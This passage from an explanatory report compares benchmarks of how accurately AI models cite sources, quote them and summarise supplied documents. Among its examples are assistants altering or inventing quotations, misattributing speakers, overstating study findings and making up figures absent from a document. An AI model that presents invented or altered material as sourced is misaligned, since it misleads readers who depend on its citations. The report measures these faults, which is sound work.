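A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why models now misdescribe real sources more than they invent them. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. Models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* explains that a few traces of an item in the training data lead the model to treat the question as answerable and fill in the rest with likely details. A paper's title appears in many places online, whereas its exact findings may appear only in the full text. On this account, a model could easily cite a real paper and still get its contents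 wrong.

#### How far to trust the judge

The content check is harder to automate than the reference check. Two postgraduates independently labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on content for 92.5% of the claims. The automated judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time on content and 97.0% on references.

The judge's 12% error rate matters much more at the lower failure rates than when a model fails three quarters of the time. If all the judge's mistakes were false alarms, they could account for about half of the 22.6% of claims for which Opus 4.5 cited a good reference that didn't support them. The mistakes probably don't all go in that direction, but the sample is too small to be sure. The comparison between results with and without search is safer because the same judge assessed both.

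### How often do human authors get this wrong?

Medical researchers have long studied this fault in their own journals. They call it a "quotation error" when a reference doesn't support the claim it is cited for, although the error usually doesn't involve a direct quotation. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

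*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies to get the 25.4% error rate mentioned earlier. Major and minor errors were about equally common. The studies differed a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the total error rate runs from 19.5% to 32.4%, and the lowest estimate from any single study was 6.7%. Less than a sixth of the errors came from citing a paper that merely repeats a fact from somewhere else.

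Later reviews found lower error rates. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, a 2017 review, put the rate at 14.5%, partly because it divided the errors by the number of cited statements instead of the number of references. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and 32,000 quotations. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, about half of them seriously, and found no significant improvement over time. The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% therefore reflects a larger collection of studies and isn't evidence that authors became more careful.

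The closest result for AI is the 15.9% in *OpenBioRQ*, which also comes from biomedicine. That is almost identical to the human rate, but an entirely wrong paper would normally count as a major error, and human authors make those in about 8% to 12% of cases. On that reading, the agents did somewhat worse than published authors. But they also had a harder task, because they were working on unsolved problems, while the human studies cover finished articles by authors who mostly wrote about their own field and had editors and reviewers. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the agents have matched doctors or that they fall well short. The human figures do rule out zero errors as the standard, since a reader who follows the references in a medical journal will regularly find one that doesn't say what the article claims.

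### Which comparisons across the years hold?

Set side by side, the results since 2023 show no obvious trend:

| Test | What the rate counts | Unsupported | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Citations in answers to everyday queries | 25.5% | People |
| SourceCheckup, 2025 | Statements in medical answers, GPT-4o with search | about 30% | A model |
| DeepResearch Bench, 2025 | Citations in long reports | 6% to 22% | A model |
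| *OpenBioRQ*, 2026 | Real citations on unsolved biomedical questions | 15.9% | A model |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Cited claims on research papers, with search | 29.6% and 52.6% | A model |

Some pairs of rows suggest rapid progress and others suggest decline, but the studies behind them can be hard to compare. The rise from 25.5% in 2023 to 52.6% in 2026 doesn't establish that citations have become twice as bad, because the first figure comes from questions such as who played guitar on a song, and the second from questions about research papers, half of them obscure. Fan and colleagues also split answers into small claims and count bad references as well as unsupported claims, whereas Liu and colleagues counted whole links.

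Apart from SourceCheckup's, these figures cover only statements that have a citation, so they are similar to citation precision. Citation recall could have changed substantially since 2023 without affecting them. In the 2023 audit, recall was lower than precision, at 51.5%, so the tests since then have mostly not measured the larger problem.

Comparisons within a single test are much safer. On HalluHard without search, the average hallucination rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, released a few months later, an error ratio of 0.83. The versions without extended reasoning improved at nearly the same rate, from 71.8% to 58.8%. OpenAI's models were therefore making fewer citation errors when answering from memory, on difficult questions that earlier tests would have missed.

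Most people now get cited answers from models with search, but HalluHard doesn't compare newer versions of these models with older ones. Fan and colleagues ran only GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 with search, both from late 2025, and didn't test an earlier version of either in the same way. They left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

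## Do models quote their sources word for word?

Recent models can usually quote a document exactly if they are given the text and explicitly told to use its exact words. In a 2026 test on medical guidelines, ten of fourteen models got at least 97% of their quotations right. Chatbots answering news questions in 2025 did much worse. But the two kinds of test are too different to show a trend, and almost nobody has repeated a measurement of quotation accuracy using the same method.

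### Why copying is hard for a language model

When a language model quotes a web page, it normally has to write the words out again one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a person can select and paste them. The model may copy the words from the page, recall them from training, or paraphrase and put quotation marks around the result, and all three look the same to the reader.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives an example of ChatGPT misquoting Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. ChatGPT wrote that he had described US tariffs as a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the EBU thinks ChatGPT probably got the phrase from them.

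Models also make mistakes when copying text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked small models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code. In some copies, the model replaced a word in the middle with a plausible wrong one. Others continued past the end of the passage. At most steps, the models gave the right token a much higher probability than any other, and the errors clustered where another token was almost as likely. This helps explain why altered quotations tend to read naturally.

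Larger models have trouble too, at least with unusual text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro long strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and asked for an exact copy. All three failed on many strings, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50%. They did worse on more repetitive strings. Wen and colleagues think models keep their place by looking for text that resembles what they have just written, not by counting positions, so a repeated pattern gives them several places to continue from. Ordinary prose repeats itself much less, so these results are weak evidence of how accurately models quote a newspaper. They may matter more for contracts with many near-identical clauses.

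### Four ways to check a quotation

The invented sleep trial from the first section can show how researchers check quotations. Its main finding reads, "Night-shift nurses fell asleep nine minutes sooner; day-shift nurses showed no change." A model might quote this as "Nurses fell asleep nineteen minutes sooner".

| Check | "Nurses fell asleep nineteen minutes sooner" | The same quotation with "nine" restored |
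|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | Fails, because of the capital N |
| Match after normalising | Fails | Passes |
| Edit distance | 4 characters out of 42 | 0 |
| Reading the words around it | Fails | Fails |

An exact match requires the same characters in the same order. Normalising both texts first removes differences that hardly anyone cares about, such as capital letters, curly quotation marks and extra spaces. Edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Turning "nine" into "nineteen" takes four insertions, so the altered quotation is about 90% similar to the original. A program that accepted anything at least 90% similar would pass it, even though the change more than doubles the reported effect of the glasses.

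With "nine" restored, the quotation passes the second and third checks but is still misleading. Pruett and Dunne found the effect only in night-shift nurses, and the model cut both that restriction and the result for day-shift nurses. A person or an automated judge has to read the whole original sentence, and sometimes the paragraph, to catch this.

A model's score can depend heavily on how matches are checked. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers, 80% of the excerpts GPT-5.4 supplied matched exactly and 95% matched under a looser rule, mainly because the model often used ellipses. An ellipsis is normal in a quotation, but it can hide a cut that changes the meaning. Most of the excerpts that didn't match had formatting differences or were faithful paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase does little harm to a reader who wants the gist, but it is still a false quotation if it's in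 quotation marks.

### The broadcasters' studies

Public broadcasters have come closest to measuring quotation accuracy repeatedly. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Nieman Lab reported that the BBC opened its website to the four assistants, asked them news questions and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics found significant problems in 51% of the answers. They also found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article.

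Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses* reports that 19% of the AI answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. Gemini, for instance, wrote that Britain's National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, but the service recommends vaping as a way to quit.

The EBU and the BBC then ran a larger study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The 271 journalists who rated the 2,709 answers didn't know which assistant had written each one. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

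Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, which include missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study, which also included some local questions.

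The journalists rated quotations separately. They checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. The EBU's counts give these shares:

| Assistant | Answers with a quotation | Significant problem | Minor problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% |
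| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% |

About 40% of the answers with quotations therefore had some problem with the quotations. One of the worst was Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is nearly the same, but Perplexity had replaced almost every important word. The answer also contained two quotations that the evaluators couldn't find anywhere.

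#### Did the assistants improve?

The drop from the BBC's 13% to the EBU's 12% doesn't show whether bad quotations became more or less common. The BBC's figure is a share of quotations, while the EBU's is a share of answers that contain quotations, which tends to be higher for the same errors. But the EBU's figure leaves out minor problems, which lowers it relative to the BBC's if the BBC counted them.

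The EBU report compares AI answers from the BBC's samples in the two rounds, 362 from December 2024 and 237 from mid-2025. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be explained by chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

The two rounds also aren't a clean comparison of model generations. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and showed no improvement in accuracy. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round look worse. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants.

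No 2026 round of the EBU's research seems to have appeared. German broadcaster DW's page *News Integrity in AI Assistants* said the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures to make its case at a United Nations side event in July 2026, judging by Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

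### Quoting on request in 2026

The best recent benchmark comes from *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested fourteen models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same relevant sections from four American clinical guidelines, so differences in search couldn't affect the results. The models were instructed to follow each clinical claim with a short verbatim quotation from the guidelines. Software then looked for each quotation in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. An automated judge decided whether the quotations were enough to support the claim.

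| Model | Quotations found in the source | Claims fully supported by a real quotation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |

The first three rows come closest to a comparison across generations. Among OpenAI's small models, bad quotations fell from 33.8% with gpt-4.1-mini to 0.9% with gpt-5-mini, an error ratio of about 0.03, then rose to 5.5% with the newer gpt-5.4-mini. The improvement may come partly from reasoning, since gpt-5-mini, unlike gpt-4.1-mini, can work through a problem before answering.

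A model's score also depends heavily on what the prompt requires. GPT-5.4's quotations matched exactly 94% of the time in the guideline test and 80% of the time in *VetScore*. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software that drafts education plans for individual pupils, only 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations from parents were verbatim, or 59% ignoring punctuation. The prompt in that study asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't tell the model to copy them exactly, and a model that can copy exactly may not do so unless told to. The sample was tiny, though, with ten interviews and, judging by the percentages, about 32 quotations from GPT-5.4.

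The news studies also didn't prompt assistants to quote exactly, so the near-perfect scores of 2026 can't show that the problems with 2025 assistants have been fixed. The only evidence across model generations is one repeated news study that doesn't report quotations separately and a few 2026 tests that happen to include some older models.

#### A real quotation can still fall short

An exact quotation doesn't always prove the claim it accompanies, as the last column of the table shows. Every quotation Claude Opus 5 gave was real, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose, but not when to start.

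In most such cases the model had quoted too little of the source rather than made something up. When the judge searched the full sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Claude models wrote longer sentences than gpt-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support with one quotation, but Claude models scored lower even on sentences of similar length. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to require support for every point in a claim, most models improved to some degree.

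These figures depend on the judge, which agreed well with two human annotators on 70 cases. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the guidelines always contained the answer.

### Taking quotation out of the model's hands

Developers can also prevent false quotations by restricting what the model can write in a quotation. An early example is GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022. It answered questions and quoted a passage from a web page as evidence. As it wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that came next on the page.

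Newer systems often use pointers, which work like Tay's identification numbers but identify sentences instead of references. The model writes its claim followed by the number of a sentence in the document, and the software displays that sentence. LongCite, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains models to cite sentences this way, and Anthropic offers developers a similar citation feature. With the sleep trial, such a system would display the whole finding, including the day-shift result. The model could still write "nineteen minutes" in its claim, but the reader would see "nine" in the source sentence next to it.

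A simpler option is to let the model write the quotation, then have software search for it in the source before anyone sees it. If the search fails, the software can remove the quotation marks or ask the model to try again. This takes little computing and works with any model, but it can reject many quotations. In the guideline test, it would have rejected 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, or 55% if the software had required an exact match.

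All these methods can guarantee that the words exist in the text the software holds, but not that the words support the claim or that the right person said them. In the EBU study, ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A string search would have passed the quotation because the phrase was in the cited source, but the speaker was the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

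Choosing the right passage is a separate problem from quoting it accurately. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them, so it can't misquote. They compared the passages it selected with those that human researchers had marked as relevant. Their best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing words and unnecessary ones, and the best large language model scored 48.7. Part of the shortfall may be due to reasonable disagreement about where a relevant passage begins and ends.

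## Are newer models more faithful to a document placed in front of them?

Most newer models stay closer to a supplied document than the models they replaced. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a leading test of this, and OpenAI's scores on it have gone up, down and up again. Overstated findings also became more common between 2023 and early 2025, at least in AI summaries of medical research.

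In all of these tests, the researchers put the text in the prompt, as in the medical-guideline test of quotations, so errors can't come from poor search results.

### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of how faithfully models summarise. It tests each model in three steps:

1. It sends the model an article and asks for a short, factual summary.
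2. It runs the summary through a detector called HHEM, a model that gives it a score between 0 and 1. Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. It divides the number of failed summaries by the number of summaries the model wrote.

The current prompt tells the model to use only the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary to no more than 20% of the article's length. If the text is missing, unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it can't summarise the text. Vectara doesn't count these refusals as hallucinations, so it also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarised.

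A model's hallucination rate is best read alongside its answer rate, because the hallucination rate leaves out articles the model refused to summarise. If a model summarises 900 of 1,000 articles and 45 of those summaries contain hallucinations, its hallucination rate is 5%. If it had also summarised the 100 articles it refused, and got 30 of them wrong, the rate would have been 7.5%.

The detector classifies each summary as a whole, so a summary with one stray detail that scores 0.49 counts the same as a wholly invented one that scores 0.02. Longer summaries also have more chances to fail, and Vectara publishes the average summary length for each model for context.

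#### The original test, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Vectara's leaderboard dates from 2023 and used 1,000 articles, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on Vectara's own work. Vectara says the leading models improved over the next two years, until so many had similar scores that the test could hardly separate them.

With 1,000 articles, a hallucination rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. A model at 1.5% and another at 2.5% could easily swap places on a different set of articles. Once the best models are that close, a new release can move up several ranks without being any more faithful.

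Vectara also changed its detector partway through the series. Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* now ranks models with HHEM-2.1 and keeps the rankings from HHEM-1.0 on a separate page. A difference between an early score and one from 2025 may therefore partly reflect the change of detector rather than a change in the models. It is also unclear how much the detector's own mistakes affect rates this low.

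### The harder test of November 2025

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the articles and revised the prompt. The new test has more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are what Vectara calls low-complexity texts, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks. The other half are more complex, such as an excerpt from a technical manual on how the state of a chip's pins determines the way it starts up. Models made more errors on the complex articles, and generally on the longer ones.

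Hallucination rates were much higher on the new test than on the old one, as Vectara had expected. A chart that joined the two versions would make models appear to get suddenly worse in late 2025 because the test became harder.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small and cheap models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had rates nearly as low. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B were all above 10%.

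With so many articles, the gap between Flash Lite's 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% can't be chance. But Gemini 3 Pro is also a larger class of model and reasons before it answers, so the gap doesn't show that newer Gemini models are less faithful. DeepSeek's results suggest that age isn't the main cause, because its newer V3.2 was among the best models and its older R1 was above 10%. R1 is a reasoning model, like several of the others with high rates.

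Vectara's second leaderboard is better for comparing model generations. It uses FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges an answer. The leaderboard tests question answering and turning data into text, as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 15.85% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.94% for GPT-4.1, which came out five months later. That is an error ratio of 0.75, and reasoning can't explain the improvement because neither is a reasoning model. The selected models on the poster range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, a wider spread than among the leading models on the original leaderboard.

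### FACTS Grounding: whole answers from a document

People also use documents to look up facts, compare ideas or get a difficult passage explained. FACTS Grounding, the document task in the FACTS suite, covers these uses as well as summaries. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 1,719 tasks. Each has a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, a user who has read about robots that clean skyscraper windows asks how they work and how they might affect the people who do that job now.

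The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average 2,500, or only a few pages. Jacovi and colleagues also left out requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the tasks are easier than much professional work.

Google DeepMind (2024) describes judging answers in two stages. An answer fails the eligibility check if it is too vague to be useful, and then fails the support check if it contains even one unsupported claim. In the original version, an answer failed the eligibility check only if all three judges agreed that it should. The final score is the share of answers that pass both checks, averaged over the judges.

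This is a strict standard. If a typical answer contained 20 claims and errors were independent, a model with only 1.4% of its claims unsupported would fail a quarter of the tasks.

#### The same tasks with new judges

In the first results, from December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 82.9%, and the margin of error was about 1.8 points, so the newer model was not clearly better. GPT-4o scored 78.8%. OpenAI's newer o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came last with 61.7%.

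LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects scores reported by developers, lists a higher score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that score is comparable with the first results, the failure rate of Google's Pro models fell from 20.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 12.2% with the 2.5 Pro preview, an error ratio of 0.61.

For version 2, Cheng and colleagues kept the tasks but replaced the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also changed the judges' instructions slightly. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, which is 13.6 points below the preview's earlier score. The preview may have differed a little from the model that Cheng and colleagues tested, and Google supplied the earlier score itself, but most of the drop probably comes from stricter judging. Putting both scores on one chart would show a decline in nearly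 the same model.

#### Successive models on version 2

The version 2 results include seven useful comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. The error ratio here counts answers that failed either check.

| Older model | Newer model | Older score | Newer score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 45.6% | 69.6% | 0.56 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 36.2% | 69.6% | 0.48 |
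| o4-mini | GPT-5 mini | 29.3% | 58.3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 69.6% | 50.0% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.8% | 62.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | 56.1% | 61.8% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 69.0% | 1.20 |

All seven differences are larger than chance would explain. Five are improvements, but two of those involve GPT-5, so they aren't independent. GPT-5 was also one of the judges, but Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own answers only about 3% higher on average than those of other models, which is far too little to explain the 24-point rise over GPT-4.1.

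GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on the other three tests in the suite, including closed-book questions, where its score dropped from 55.8% to 43.2%. Its fall on the document test therefore probably has a general cause, perhaps the settings Cheng and colleagues used, rather than a specific loss of skill with documents. The fall didn't last. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported in March that GPT-5.2 led the FACTS Grounding leaderboard on Kaggle with 76.17%, a result that a trend line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would have forecast badly.

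Gemini 3 Pro is a different case, because it got much better at almost everything else. Its closed-book score rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, and it improved on questions that need a search. Its score with a document may have fallen because a model with more stored knowledge can add more that isn't in the document, and the support check penalises such additions even when they are true. That is only a guess, and longer answers could also lower the score. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same error rate per claim as Gemini 2.5 Pro but made 25% more claims in each answer, its expected score would be 68.9% (0.742^1.25), almost exactly its actual score.

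The best score has risen much less than the scores of individual companies. It went from 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.17% for GPT-5.2, each with a margin of error of about two points. The improvement in the table above is mostly OpenAI and Anthropic catching up with a level Google had already reached.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can also go wrong by reporting a real finding without its limits, as in the overstated version of the invented sleep trial. A judge might well accept that version, because the paper does report an effect in nurses.

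Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this fault in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised abstracts and full articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion "generalised" if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, or which ones, the researchers studied ("parental warmth is protective").
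- It put the result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the original sample.
- It recommended an action.

One of the original papers found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two weekly doses and reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

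#### Older and newer models on the same abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the older models on 200 abstracts and the newer ones on 100, so the overall percentages aren't directly comparable. But all the models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, and these are the results for that shared set with the simplest prompt. Only 20 of the original abstracts had a generalised conclusion.

| Company | Summaries with a generalised conclusion, from oldest model to newest |
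|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50%, ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B 51%, Llama 3.3 70B 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |

The Llama comparison is the cleanest. Peters and Chin-Yee ran both models the same way, with the same randomness setting, and both have 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain why the newer one generalised so much more often. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they used the newer models through the chat websites, which have their own settings, and at least some of the older ones through the developers' interface.

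Peters and Chin-Yee regard Claude as an exception to the trend, because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in their statistical model. But the raw count for the medical abstracts rose from 19 out of 100 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is unlikely to be chance. Claude was still more faithful than most of its rivals, but it seems to have been getting less faithful too. ChatGPT-4.5 is a more convincing exception, at least when compared with ChatGPT-4o.

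Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies tended to make things worse. ChatGPT-4o's share rose from 65% to 80%, and DeepSeek's from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%, which could be chance. Turning the randomness setting to zero helped, but most chat website users can't change it.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be the cause. Developers often train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. If raters like confident, broad statements, the model will learn to drop qualifications. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

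#### Is a broader claim always an error?

The method counts some harmless changes in wording. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. That counts as an overgeneralisation because the tense changed, though many doctors would write the same sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so some of the increase in overgeneralisation between model generations may be a change of style.

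Their comparison with human writers suggests there is more to it. They took 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds exaggerate the difference when something is common. If 40% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did. The experts were writing for other experts, however, and a university press office might have done worse.

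The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Some later evidence suggests that the tendency persists, though it comes from a survey, not from summaries. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements more highly than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked it.

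### How do the models of 2026 compare with people?

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The sources included very long documents, sets of documents, and European laws in 24 languages. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

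The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and for how much information they contained. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. Some earlier studies found that readers liked models' summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues think this is partly because those studies asked for an overall preference, which lets smooth writing make up for missing content.

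They also had software check individual claims. The human summaries did better on average when it checked against outside knowledge. When it checked only against the source, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one of the five collections, the one in which writers explain science to the public. A human writer who explains a technical term adds something the paper doesn't say, and a strict test of faithfulness counts that as a fault even if the reader needed the explanation.

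On narrower tasks, models can do very well. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 items from model-written lists of the main contributions of 50 research papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the items and partly supported the rest. Authors usually state their contributions plainly, so the model has little to work out. Neither of these results compares older models with newer ones, so they don't show how fast models are improving.

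### What if the answer isn't there?

The model doesn't always have a document that contains the answer. An upload can fail, or the user can ask for a figure that the document doesn't give. The model should then say that the document or figure is missing, but a question about "the 2024 churn rate in this report" gives it most of what it needs to invent a plausible number.

*HALC-Bench*, a test by Dilmegani updated in August 2026, has 204 questions about this kind of missing figure, a metric that does not exist in the target document. It places the material at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, which is all the text a model can take in at once. A higher score means the model made up evidence less often.

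| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (working as an agent) | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8's result is surprising because it was one of only two models out of 26 that ever declined to answer in the biomedical reference test. A model that sometimes declines to answer from memory can still make mistakes about a document it has been given. Fable 5 worked as an agent, which may have let it search the text step by step, so the difference between it and Opus 4.8 may overstate how quickly Anthropic's models improved. A perfect score on 204 questions is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

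A missing document may be easier to notice than a single figure missing from hundreds of pages. Vectara's prompt gives models a set reply for missing text, but Vectara always supplies an article, so its leaderboard doesn't measure how often models would use that reply.

### Which series improved?

The results fall into three groups if each comparison stays within one version of one test.

| Direction | Series |
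|---|---|
| Better | OpenAI from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 on FACTS version 2, despite the fall with GPT-5.1; Anthropic on FACTS version 2; GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 on FaithJudge |
| Flat | The leading models on Vectara's original test by 2025; Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash on FACTS version 1; the best score on FACTS version 2 |
| Worse | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on FACTS version 2; GPT-4o to o1-preview on FACTS version 1; overgeneralised medical summaries up to early 2025, except with ChatGPT-4.5 |

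The first and last rows can both be right, because the tests measure different faults. A model can stop adding facts that aren't in the document and still leave out the conditions attached to the facts that are. Leaderboards mainly reward models for not adding facts, so a developer that trained a model to do well on them would have little reason to notice missing conditions. The newer model is usually the better choice for finding out what a contract says about termination, but the evidence up to early 2025 doesn't show that it is better for someone deciding on a treatment from a summary of a trial.

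## Is a flat score a real plateau or a limit of the measurement?

Some scores in the last section hardly moved as newer models came out. The models may have stopped improving, but an imperfect judge can also make steady progress look like a plateau. Changing the test, judge or raters can hide progress or create the appearance of it.

### How a judge's mistakes flatten a trend

An automated judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. The observed error rate combines the two:

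observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. If a model makes errors in 2% of its answers, the judge flags 6.5% of all answers (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05). If a newer model halves the true error rate to 1%, the judge still flags 5.75%, so a 50% drop in errors looks like a drop of about 12%.

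Even a perfect model would score 5% with this judge. The table shows six imaginary generations of models, each with half the errors of the one before.

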